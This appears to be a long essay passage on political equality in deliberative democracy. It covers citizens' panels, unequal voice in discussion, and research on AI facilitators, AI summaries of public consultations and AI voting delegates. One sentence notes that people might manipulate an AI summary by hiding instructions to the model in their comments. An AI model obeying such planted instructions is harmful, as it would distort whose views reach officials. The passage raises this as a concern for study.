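Another defence is that the panel decides as everyone else would have decided with the same information. Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that this defence combines two incompatible claims: that the panel mirrors the people, and that discussion filters out poorly informed opinions. If the panel's authority comes from better judgment, it needn't mirror the people, and a panel of experts might do better. If its authority comes from being like everyone else, discussion weakens that authority, because members who change their minds no longer think like the people outside.

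Lafont adds that citizens disagree about values as well as facts. Panel members in the minority have studied the same evidence as the majority, so a resident who wasn't there can't assume they would have sided with the majority. As with the silent renters in the street consultation, even a perfect estimate of absent residents' views wouldn't give those residents influence.

Lee, in *Empowered mini-publics*, replies that members of a panel with binding powers remain ordinary, accountable and connected to the wider public. Most people don't have a seat in an elected legislature either, but voters can choose and remove legislators. Residents cannot choose or remove the members of a panel drawn by lot, so the panel would have to be held accountable in another way, such as by a public vote on its proposals.

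Lafont's criticism does not apply to most existing assemblies. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* notes that the vast majority contribute to policy that others make. Lafont supports some of these uses. For example, a minority could challenge the majority in public debate by pointing to a panel that came to share the minority's view after studying the evidence. In Ireland, assemblies recommended legalising same-sex marriage and abortion, and voters then decided both questions by referendum. This gives every voter an equal say in the final decision, though not in writing the proposal. Voters who don't know the assembly's reasons may also reject a good recommendation. Lafont would rather accept that risk and work to inform the public than let an assembly make the decision.

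## Equal voice in discussion

A lottery can give residents equal chances of joining a panel, but some members may still have much more influence than others once the discussion starts. Votes are easy to equalise because each can count once, but people influence a discussion by persuading one another, and a good argument should change more minds than a bad one.

In *What Sort of Political Equality Does Deliberative Democracy Require?* (1997), the political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson argue for equal opportunity to influence others, not equal influence. Nobody should be able to win by making threats or controlling the agenda. People also need to be able to put their claims in a form that others find persuasive, and those who have had little chance to develop this ability may need extra resources. On this account, a speaker who persuades nobody has no grounds for complaint if the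 others listened properly and found the argument weak.

### Access, speaking time, uptake and effect

Suppose four residents spend an hour discussing whether to close the main street. Ana and Cleo, the two women, speak for 25 and 5 minutes. Ben and Dev, the two men, speak for 20 and 10. An observer who counts who attends and who speaks at least once will find that all four have access to the discussion. Ana speaks five times as long as Cleo, but a comparison of speaking time by gender would show no difference, because the women and the men each speak for 30 minutes in total.

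The Gini coefficient turns everyone's share of the talk into a single measure of inequality. If n people speak for x_1, …, x_n minutes, it is the sum of the differences between every pair, divided by n times the total:

G = Σ_(i<j) |x_i − x_j| / (n × Σ x_i)

The six differences are 5, 20, 15, 15, 10 and 5 minutes, which add up to 70, so G = 70/(4 × 60) = 0.29. G would be 0 if everyone spoke equally and 0.75, the maximum for four people, if one person spoke for the whole hour. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) adjusts for small groups so that 1 always means complete inequality. Dividing by 0.75 puts this group at 0.39 on such a scale. Neither figure shows who did the talking or, as *A Sociophysics Approach to Measuring Democracy* (2026) notes, the total amount of discussion.

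Speaking time is also a poor measure of uptake. Cleo might use her five minutes to point out that the closure would cut off a clinic, and the others might spend the rest of the hour discussing it, or ignore her until Ben makes the same point. The Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 for studying parliamentary debates, measures part of this. Coders score each speech for how well the speaker justifies demands and whether the speaker ignores, belittles or values opposing arguments. These scores describe the speaker, so to measure Cleo's uptake, coders would also have to record whose points the others answered.

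Researchers usually estimate a speaker's effect on the conclusion by asking participants for their opinions before and after the discussion. If the group moves towards one speaker's original view, that speaker may have persuaded them, but the briefing papers may also have influenced them. Unequal effect is not always unfair. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to participants selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, as Knight and Johnson would hope.

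### Sanders's objection

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that discussion favours people whom others already listen to. Much of the evidence came from juries. According to Siu's summary in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (2017), men and people with higher-status jobs speak more on juries, and jurors who speak more tend to have more influence. More educated jurors also speak more, but contribute only slightly more facts.

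Sanders thought that some speakers lack "epistemological authority", the ability to get others to acknowledge their arguments. Knight and Johnson's extra resources might help people who argue badly, but a juror who argues well may still be ignored because of race or sex, and training that juror does not change the listeners. Sanders therefore wanted more room for testimony, in which people describe their own experience without first having to present it as a contribution to the common good.

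### Gender, numbers and the decision rule

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested whether a group's gender make-up and voting rule affect women's voice. In their experiment, 94 groups discussed how to distribute money. The researchers randomly assigned people at two US sites to groups of five, according to the Social Science Research Council article *Democracy and Influence in Small Groups*. They varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously.

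In most groups, women spoke for less than 75% as long as men. At 75%, a woman in a group with four men would have about 16% of the speaking time instead of 20%. The gap disappeared when women were many and the group used majority rule. It also disappeared when women were few but the group had to agree unanimously, which makes a lone woman harder to ignore because the others need her consent. Being outnumbered doesn't explain the whole gap, since under majority rule women in the minority spoke less than men in the minority.

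The same experiments provide evidence about uptake. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found that under majority rule, outnumbered women received more hostile than supportive interruptions. Both the women and the other members then saw these women as less influential. Groups in which women had more authority also chose to be more generous to the poor, so unequal voice may have affected the decisions.

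These results matter for panels that satisfy a gender quota. If organisers randomly divide ten women and ten men among four tables, each table has about a 14% chance of getting exactly one woman. The organisers can avoid this by balancing the tables as well as the panel. Requiring unanimity might also help a lone woman, but it would let any member block a decision.

### Evidence from Deliberative Polls

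The political scientist James Fishkin designed Deliberative Polls to avoid many of the problems Sanders described. Organisers recruit a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing materials, and have them alternate between discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts. Trained moderators encourage everyone to speak. Participants report their opinions privately before and after, and the group doesn't have to reach a decision.

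Siu studied five US polls with 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. Men and women did not differ significantly in speaking time, number of words or number of statements. People with higher incomes used more speaking time and more words but spoke less often. In a poll on health care and education, non-white participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes and white participants for 13.

Siu then checked whether groups moved towards the original opinions of their more privileged members. If privilege made no difference, this should happen about half the time.

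| Advantaged members | Share of groups that moved towards their average opinion |
| --- | --- |
| Men | 51.5% |
| Graduates | 54.2% |
| People with higher incomes | 52.6% |
| White people | 48.4% |

A larger dataset, from 21 Deliberative Polls in several countries, supports the same conclusion. Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, groups moved towards the opinions of men, the better educated or the better off slightly less than half the time.

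This is good evidence that discussion need not favour the privileged, but it doesn't refute Sanders's objection to ordinary meetings. Only two of Siu's five polls had transcripts that identified individual speakers, so the comparisons of speaking time appear to come from those two. Both took place online, where participants queued to speak and moderators could mute them. The groups were also about half male, and nobody had to win a majority vote, so they lacked the conditions in which Karpowitz and colleagues found the largest gap.

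Average opinions can also hide inequality between individuals. If one graduate pulls a group to the left and another pulls a different group to the right, graduates overall may appear to have no special influence. Siu did test whether people who spoke more had more influence, whatever their background, and found no significant effect, but that test also used only two polls.

### Fishkin's trilemma

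Fishkin argues that political equality, mass participation and deliberation are hard to achieve all at once. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for each pair of these goals. A large election achieves equality and mass participation without much deliberation. An online forum can combine participation with discussion, but organised groups may dominate it. A Deliberative Poll achieves equality and deliberation, but only for a small number of people.

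Time is one reason for the trilemma. In an hour, 12 people can each speak for five minutes. If 10,000 residents each had five minutes, the meeting would last 833 hours.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) argues that language models remove this limit because they can take in many contributions at once. This is a proposal, not an experimental result, and it addresses only half of the problem. Even if software could read 10,000 comments at once, a resident reading 250 words a minute would need about 133 hours to read them all, assuming 200 words per comment. The software would have to choose which comments each resident saw. Residents would have equal opportunities to speak, but how much consideration their comments received would depend on the software's choices. The Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups to endorse, leaves others to manage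 speaking time.

Another approach is to hold many small discussions at once. With 1,000 groups of ten, each resident could speak for six minutes in an hour. Training 1,000 moderators would be expensive, but Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI moderation adds little cost per participant because most of the cost is computing. Each person would speak to only nine others, and the town would still need a fair way to combine 1,000 discussions. Still, the discussions themselves could be equal if AI facilitators can do what trained moderators do.

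### Can AI facilitators even out participation?

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a host city for a sporting event. Each member had only some of the facts, which made an inferior city look best, so the group could identify the best city only by combining what its members knew. Some groups had no help, some saw a message encouraging them to share information, and others had an untrained human or GPT-4o as a facilitator. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and often invited quiet members by name to contribute.

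| | No help | Message | Human | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts shared favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

GPT-4o brought more people's knowledge into the discussion without increasing the number of messages, but the groups didn't make better decisions. The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant. In every condition, many groups heard enough to choose the best city but chose another. Their choices depended more on facts about the city that had looked best at the start. There is no sign that the groups made more use of what people contributed.

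A more recent experiment had nearly the opposite result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a similar task, choosing the best of three job candidates. GPT-5, which wasn't told which candidate was best, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued for alternatives when a group seemed to agree too quickly. The share of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%, whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Yet members' word counts remained about as unequal as without GPT-5.

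These groups probably made better use of what their members knew, which would improve uptake. When GPT-5 addressed the whole group, members also shared more of the facts about the best candidate that only one person had, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 without help. The experiment can't show which of the three techniques worked. A group can also get the right answer by listening only to its best-informed member, so a correct decision doesn't prove that members had equal voice. And many political questions have no agreed right answer to test a facilitator against.

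*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide donations among charities. The task had no right answer. Participants preferred having an AI facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but inequality in the number of turns hardly changed. In the second study, it averaged 2.22 without a facilitator and 2.39 or 2.14 with one, depending on the facilitator's instructions.

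The facilitators also wrote a lot. In the groups with GPT-5 mini, the model wrote an average of 579 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote about 100. A measure of inequality among the human participants does not include the model's share of the discussion.

The facilitators also affected some of the decisions. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one facilitator than without any, and 3.8 points less with another. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators repeated unusual proposals, making them more prominent. If so, some members' ideas were taken up more because the software repeated them. Parisi and colleagues had not designed the studies to test this, so the explanation is tentative.

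Whether people feel included is a poor way to judge a facilitator. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a model develop its own facilitation rules from records of earlier discussions. In 154 new groups, people felt more heard than in the earlier ones, and members of the same group differed less in how heard they felt. But the researchers compared groups from two separate studies, and feeling heard isn't the same as having one's points answered.

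Other attempts to equalise talking have shown little effect. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) reports no significant change when AI teammates joined groups of learners, but participation was already fairly equal. In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026), speaking time looked more balanced after AI feedback, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

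A designer who mainly wants equal speaking time can use a queue with time limits, which doesn't require a language model. Uptake is harder to improve. Software could keep a list of points that nobody has answered and show it to the group before a vote. This would give the group another chance to respond to Cleo's point about the clinic, without the software having to rate how good the point was.

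### Speech recognition and translation

Software that processes speech in a meeting can pass on only the words it recognises. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from five large technology companies. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now old, so the gap may be different today.

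A modest gap in transcription error rates can produce a larger gap in how often speakers' points survive. Suppose a point survives only if the software transcribes three key words correctly, and treat the error rates as the independent chance of getting each word wrong. White speakers' points would then survive 0.81³ = 53% of the time, and Black speakers' points 0.65³ = 27% of the time. Organisers could let people correct their transcripts, but the people whose transcripts had the most errors would have to spend the most time correcting them.

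Enríquez and colleagues point out that public meetings often exclude non-native speakers, and that language models can help them take part by translating in real time and simplifying difficult language. But translation errors can distort a participant's argument, and delays can make it harder to join in. The unassisted groups that Parisi and colleagues studied exchanged about one message every 20 seconds. At that pace, someone whose translation takes 20 seconds is always about one message behind, and translating their reply adds another delay. A facilitator could hold back each new message until everyone has the previous one in their own language, which would slow the discussion but give everyone the same chance to answer.

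## AI summaries and group statements: whose views survive

Officials who miss a public discussion usually learn about it from a written summary, and nobody can carefully read every comment in a consultation that draws tens of thousands. When a language model writes the summary, a resident's influence depends partly on whether the summary includes their point.

### Minority opinions in AI summaries

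*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing how well models summarise public opinion. Five of its ten questions had two opposing sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and the other five were open, such as how to improve tipping. For each question, 300 Americans wrote their opinions, 3,000 in total. Five models then wrote a total of 750 summaries of these opinions.

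Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one question and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their own perspective, how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on these ratings to predict how well a summary represents a given opinion. They then used it to score summaries by 18 models, from GPT-5 to a very small version of Alibaba's Qwen.

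To study people with minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. They also used software to find opinions whose meaning was unusual compared with others on the same side or topic. The table shows how far each group's average representation score, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from everyone else's.

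| Group | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who thought their opinion was unusual | up to 0.08 lower | about 0.02 lower |
| Opinions that software classed as unusual | 0.03 lower | 0.04 lower |
| Opinions chosen at random | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

One step on the five-point rating scale equals 0.125, so even the largest gap is only about two-thirds of a step. But the gaps were consistent. Across all ten questions, opinions that software classed as unusual scored 0.036 lower on average, compared with 0.001 lower for randomly chosen ones. The gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for all 18 models, strong or weak. Newer models have since replaced them, but these results give little reason to expect that a more capable model would close the gap.

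Of the people who felt outnumbered or made a rare argument, fewer than 10% did both. One person felt outnumbered but, like many others, was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. Another made the very rare argument that tariffs were good for public discussion of race, but did not feel unusual. A council that asked residents whether they felt outnumbered would therefore miss most of the rare arguments.

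The study's main weakness is DeliberationJudge, whose scores correlate with people's ratings at only about 0.5. It may have learned to give unusual opinions low scores even when a summary includes them. The random groups don't rule this out, because most randomly chosen opinions are ordinary. Ratings from people who hold the minority views would be better evidence.

### Canada's consultation on AI

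In October 2025 the Canadian government consulted the public on a national AI strategy. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, reports that the government received 64,600 responses to 26 questions and analysed them with models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the government said that human reviewers had "validated and refined" the analysis and that it had taken some of its report's text directly from the AI output. Geist complains that the government's summary largely omits experts' disagreements about how to regulate AI.

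Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, used software that represents meaning as numbers to measure how closely the official summaries matched 5,253 submissions on two topics. The first version of the paper reported that the summaries covered the submissions worse than randomly chosen submissions would have. A revised version compared the summaries with random text of exactly the same length and reported that the summaries did better on average, but whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the software.

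In both versions, coverage was worst for people who criticised educational technology or distrusted AI and its oversight. In the first version, 88% of submissions in the most distrustful group fell below the cut-off for adequate coverage. Yet the six-sentence summary on trust included a sentence about strong scepticism. A low score may therefore mean that a summary mentions a view briefly or in general terms rather than omitting it.

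The first version also followed 2,392 people who wrote about both topics, of whom 154 fell below the cut-off on both. That is nearly three times the number expected if the two results were unrelated. Mahajan attributes this partly to how people write, since short answers had lower coverage. But someone who distrusts AI in schools probably distrusts it elsewhere too, so their opinions may also explain why the same people had low coverage twice.

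Brevity doesn't fully explain the gaps. In the revised version, summaries of the same length made by selecting existing text covered the submissions better, both on average and for those that fared worst.

### What evaluations of Consult measured

Consult, the British government's tool, first produces a list of themes for each question, which officials edit. A language model then assigns those themes to each response. A view can disappear if it is left off the list or if the model misses it in a response.

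The government team that built Consult evaluated it on the Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score of 0.76 against expert reviewers. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other. The Scottish reviewers saw Consult's choices before making their own, so they may have accepted some themes they wouldn't have picked themselves.

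This score measures agreement with human coders, not whether respondents have an equal voice. It weights every response equally, so long responses don't dominate, but an average can hide whose views the tool misses. Suppose 1,000 responses each give one reason. If Consult classifies 970 correctly and misses the same rare reason in the other 30, it scores 0.97, far above what human reviewers achieve.

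Something like this may have happened in Scotland. Reviewers used the label "Other", for reasons missing from the list, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Consult had apparently recorded many people who gave an unlisted reason as having given none. Some of the reviewers' "Other" labels were mistakes or just marked negative comments. Reviewers later said that Consult's original, longer list had covered most of the missing themes, so these views probably disappeared when Consult and the officials shortened the list.

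Makinson and colleagues reply that the differences had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which they consider the main driver of policy recommendations. On one question with ten themes, no theme moved more than one place, though the two most common swapped. Rankings are a sensible test of whether a summary reports what most people said, but they would hardly change if the summary dropped a reason given by 30 people.

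The UK government has also checked whether CAT, the Department for Transport's tool, is less accurate for people with certain protected characteristics, which is a test of demographic fairness. The team warned that a model may do worse on slang or poor English, Computer Weekly reports. People of any race or sex can write that way, so a test of equal voice would also have to compare accuracy by writing style.

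### The Habermas Machine

Instead of listing themes, a model can write a single statement for a group to endorse. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues explain the overall procedure, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) gives details of the voting:

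1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements that try to express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on that member's written opinion.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time and relies on the largest majorities if the results form a cycle.
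5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four statements. The members rank these themselves, and the Schulze method again picks the winner.
6. Members write critiques of the winning statement. The system uses these to produce revised statements, which the members also rank.
7. Members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The researchers published results in 2024 from experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. About 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by people acting as mediators, according to Zaghouani. Participants also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and fairer, and groups were less divided afterwards. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that support tended to grow more for majority positions than for minority ones.

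In their 2026 reassessment, Tessler and colleagues say that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the statements revised after the critiques gave minority opinions more than a proportional weight. This may be because people who disagree with a statement write more in their critiques, so the model reads more text from them when it revises. Whether the extra weight is unfair depends on how others use the statement. It would mislead a council that took the statement as a measure of the group's opinion, but if the statement is meant as a compromise, moving towards those who object is part of its purpose.

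The simulated election counts each person's predicted ranking once, but this treats people equally only if the predictions are equally accurate for everyone. Suppose three of five members prefer statement X to statement Y. If the model wrongly predicts that one of the three prefers Y, Y wins by three to two. Tessler and colleagues warn that models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, and suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. An equal vote also doesn't guarantee good options. The designers made sure that the model didn't propose the same statement twice, but not that its candidates covered the group's range of opinions.

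Members' approval is also weak evidence that they agree. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that approval can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the model just found wording everyone could accept. The members never talked to one another directly. Five residents might all endorse a statement that the council should "balance access and safety" and still disagree about whether to close the main street.

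The experiments used groups of up to five. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest forming 100 groups of ten, combining the groups' statements ten at a time, and then combining the ten results. People can check the statement at each level, but the method has the same weakness as summarising comments in batches. Thirty residents who share a concern would each be outnumbered nine to one if they sat in 30 different groups, but unanimous if they filled three groups.

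### How much space should a view held by 3% get?

Those 30 residents are 3% of the town. Beth Simone Noveck, in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), argues that AI-assisted listening should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, let readers trace claims to their sources, let people contest how it represents them, and connect to real decisions. These are good requirements, but they don't determine how much space a summary should give to 3% of commenters.

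Suppose 1,000 people comment on closing the main street, and 30 of them say it would cut off the only step-free route to a clinic. The council wants a 500-word summary.

| Standard | The 30 who mention the clinic | One person with a unique reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Space in proportion to numbers | 15 words | Half a word |
| A minimum for every distinct argument | One entry | One entry |
| Equal fidelity to each person | As accurate an account as anyone else gets | As accurate an account as anyone else gets |

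Proportional space treats people equally in an obvious sense, since each person gets half a word. The point about the clinic fits in fifteen words, but in a 100-word summary it would get only three. Proportional space also wastes space on repetition. If 300 people send the same letter from a drivers' club, the letter gets 150 words, although one sentence could report both its argument and the number of senders.

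Giving every argument a minimum amount of space in the summary fits the idea that political equality means equal consideration, because officials need to see a reason only once to consider it. But it is hard to decide which arguments are distinct. A model could treat the concerns of wheelchair users, parents with prams and people on crutches as one argument or as three. There may also be too many arguments to fit, since 80 arguments at 12 words each would take up 960 words. The summary would also have to show how many people made each argument, or rare and common ones would look equally popular.

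Equal fidelity requires a summary to represent each person as accurately as it represents everyone else. DeliberationBank's comparison of average scores comes closest to testing this. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) applies a version of this standard to groups, under which summaries of debates should be equally accurate for speakers of every party and language. It also distinguishes leaving people out from misrepresenting them. A summary saying that the 30 residents wanted better access to the clinic would include them but misrepresent them by omitting their objection to the closure.

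Equal fidelity alone is too easy to satisfy. The summary "Residents raised a range of concerns" meets the standard because it represents all 1,000 people equally poorly. The standard therefore also needs a minimum level of accuracy, which a short summary may not be able to reach for everyone.

Whether a summary is judged representative can depend on the standard used. Zaghouani proposes a coverage score that averages how well a statement matches each cluster of opinions, with clusters weighted equally or by size, as the designer chooses. Suppose a summary scores 0.9 for a cluster of 970 people and 0.3 for the 30 who mention the clinic. Its coverage is 0.88 if the clusters are weighted by size and 0.60 if they are weighted equally. Zaghouani would also flag any cluster that scores below 0.7, which would catch the omission under either weighting.

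Experiments with online reviews had similar results. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared a method that selects reviews in proportion to how common each opinion is with one that selects for variety. The proportional method led by 8 percentage points when language models judged whether answers reflected how common each view was, but had almost no lead when they judged only whether answers mentioned every view.

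For a consultation, the council can avoid much of the conflict by stating each distinct reason once and saying how many people gave it. "Thirty people said the closure would cut off the clinic's step-free route" takes 12 words and doesn't exaggerate their numbers. Asking a model to count opinions before it writes may help. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes earlier research in which doing so improved larger models' coverage of minority opinions, but helped smaller models less reliably. If the full list is too long, the council could put it in an appendix. Some councillors will read only the front page, so that page should at least point them to rare reasons that could change the decision, such as losing access to a clinic.

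### Why should the losing side accept an AI summary?

Suppose the council closes the street after reading an AI summary that barely mentions the clinic. Lazar and Manuali ask why the losing side should accept the result. People who lose a vote can see the rule and recount the ballots, but nobody can inspect a language model in the same way, and a second run may produce a different summary. The losing side can always say that the summary was wrong. When the stakes are high, people may also try to manipulate the summary, for instance by hiding instructions to the model in their comments.

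Lazar and Manuali raise this objection most forcefully against models that combine opinions into a verdict. They are more open to summaries, which could help governments use what the public tells them, but they doubt that current models are accurate enough. They cite research suggesting that models reproduce common, uninformative points well and miss rare, important ones. When researchers used models to summarise public comments to a US government agency, the summaries often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways.

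Human summarisers also make mistakes. In the earlier evaluation of Consult, two reviewers chose exactly the same themes for only 62% of responses. Officials get tired, have political opinions, and can't show exactly how they turned 1,000 comments into two pages.

Lazar and Manuali accept that people are biased, but give three reasons to expect more from a model. Others can hold a human summariser accountable. Different people's biases tend to cancel out, whereas one model can repeat the same bias in a vast number of summaries. And because developers can work directly on a model's ability to summarise, they should aim higher than human performance.

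The worry about repetition is the most convincing. The British government runs around 600 consultations a year, according to Makinson and colleagues, so a blind spot in one shared tool could affect hundreds of decisions. The claim that human biases cancel out is weaker for a single consultation, where a few colleagues in one department may share the same assumptions. A named official can be accountable for a summary written by AI, if they have checked it well enough for that accountability to mean something.

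Designers can also make summaries easier to check. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system for analysing responses to a European Union consultation on digital fairness, which received 4,325. Readers can trace any claim the system extracts back to the paragraph it came from. This helps them check what a summary includes, but a summary can quote real comments throughout and still leave out the point the 30 residents made.

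The 30 residents would need to trace from their comments to the summary. Zaghouani proposes letting participants look up what their contribution influenced and challenge any clause that misrepresents them. The residents could then discover before the council votes that the summary omits the clinic. But a right to challenge mainly helps people with the time and confidence to use it, so the council should also look for missing points itself.

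## AI delegates and mass-produced comments: one voice per person

A resident who has no time to answer a consultation, let alone check the summary, could leave both to an AI delegate. An organisation can also use the language models behind such delegates to send thousands of comments under other people's names. In both cases, giving each comment equal weight no longer guarantees that each person has one voice.

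### How a delegate predicts a vote

To build a delegate, developers give a model information about a person and ask how that person would vote. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) describes a simple version in which the prompt contains a written profile of the voter and a policy proposal, and the model returns a yes or a no with a reason. The model sometimes changes its vote when developers instruct it to serve the person's long-term interests instead of following the person's views.

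A delegate's profile of a person can be very thin. In the Brazilian study of delegates, described in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), 267 online volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six language models on half the volunteers and tested them on the other half, for whom the models received only facts such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The best model predicted 76.7% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models beat a rule that assumes people always prefer their own candidate's policies. But in some cases, swapping the order of the two policies changed more than 30% of a model's predictions. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better. Gudiño-Rosero does not consider the technology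 ready for use.

Interviews give a model more information about a person. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had an AI interviewer talk to 90 Americans, then asked GPT-4.1 to predict their positions on two policies from the transcripts. It was right 82% of the time on average. But the interviewer had asked about those same two policies, which made the task easier than predicting someone's opinion on a new question.

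Low, Duys and colleagues (2026, *HABERMOLT*) launched Habermolt, a public platform where an agent interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks for open discussions that its notes seem to cover, writes an opinion and ranks the statements that other agents have proposed. It can do this without the user knowing that the discussion exists. Low and colleagues did not compare these opinions with users' own votes, but they found that opinions written from notes resembled one another more (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that agents gave the model's usual answer when their notes contained little about the topic.

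### Unequal accuracy is unequal influence

All six models in the Brazilian study predicted the choices of liberals more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and the choices of college-educated people more accurately than those of other people. The gaps remained when the researchers trained the models on equal numbers of people from each group. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites earlier work in which models predicted majority groups better than minorities, and other work in which more personal information reduced such bias.

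To see what this does to influence, let W be what a person wants and V how their delegate votes. The person's influence over the delegate is the difference that changing their mind would make to its vote:

influence = P(V = yes | W = yes) − P(V = yes | W = no)

A person's control over their delegate's vote is the probability that it votes yes when they favor a proposal, minus the probability that it votes yes when they oppose it. If the delegate is right with probability a in both cases, this equals a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1. A person controls 0.8 of a vote at 90% accuracy and 0.4 at 70%. Each delegate's ballot has the same voting power, but people with 90% accurate delegates have twice as much control over their ballots as people with 70% accurate delegates.

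Suppose 1,000 residents send AI delegates to vote on closing the main street, and the software predicts homeowners' views with 90% accuracy and renters' with 70%.

| | Homeowners | Renters | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Want the closure | 200 | 320 | 520 |
| Oppose it | 300 | 180 | 480 |
| Delegates for, on average | 210 | 278 | 488 |
| Delegates against, on average | 290 | 222 | 512 |

The residents favour the closure by 40 votes, but their delegates reject it by 24 votes on average. If the errors are independent, the delegates get the wrong result about five times in six.

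Doubling the renters' votes would correct the imbalance on average, but it would not make any renter's delegate more likely to vote as that renter wanted. Letting people see and change their delegate's vote before it counts would be better, though few may bother. Habermolt lets users edit everything their agents write and sends them a weekly email about it, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform had ever revised one.

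### When the delegate votes for the group

Measuring only accuracy can also miss a complete loss of influence. If 70% of renters want the closure and the software votes yes for every renter, it is right 70% of the time. But a renter who changed their mind would still get a yes vote, so by the formula each renter's influence is 1 − 1 = 0. The same happens whenever software predicts from demographics alone, because two people with the same profile get the same vote, whatever their own views.

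The guess may be poor. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used mainly a version of GPT-6 to simulate 640 South Koreans, then compared the simulated answers with national surveys. When two simulated people had the same sex, age group, education and region, they picked the same pair of options 46–47% of the time. Two real respondents who matched on those traits did so only 4–8% of the time.

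The simulation was also unreliable in predicting which demographic groups were more supportive. In 110 comparisons between groups, it matched the survey in 49 cases, reversed the order in 51 and produced ties in the rest. For example, 53% of real respondents aged 60 or over preferred stronger environmental penalties to voluntary efforts, compared with 32% of the simulated ones. Adding a detailed life story to the four demographic facts did not bring the answers closer to the surveys. Agents built from the survey answers of 498 real people in a 2017 poll about nuclear reactors also failed to reproduce the panel's initial opinions.

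### Delegates that argue

Some delegates negotiate as well as vote. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested agents that each interview one person and then discuss with other agents how to divide a budget among four AI policy priorities. In 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people, they varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each person wanted.

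Agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less got results closer to what their person wanted, as did agents that spoke later in the round. Influence also depended on the underlying model, with agents on Claude Opus 5 having the most and those on Mistral Large the least. Giving each person one agent therefore doesn't give people equal influence, and anyone who writes shrewder instructions or pays for a better model could gain an advantage. A council could give everyone the same model, limit message length and rotate the speaking order, but residents could still instruct their agents to cooperate less.

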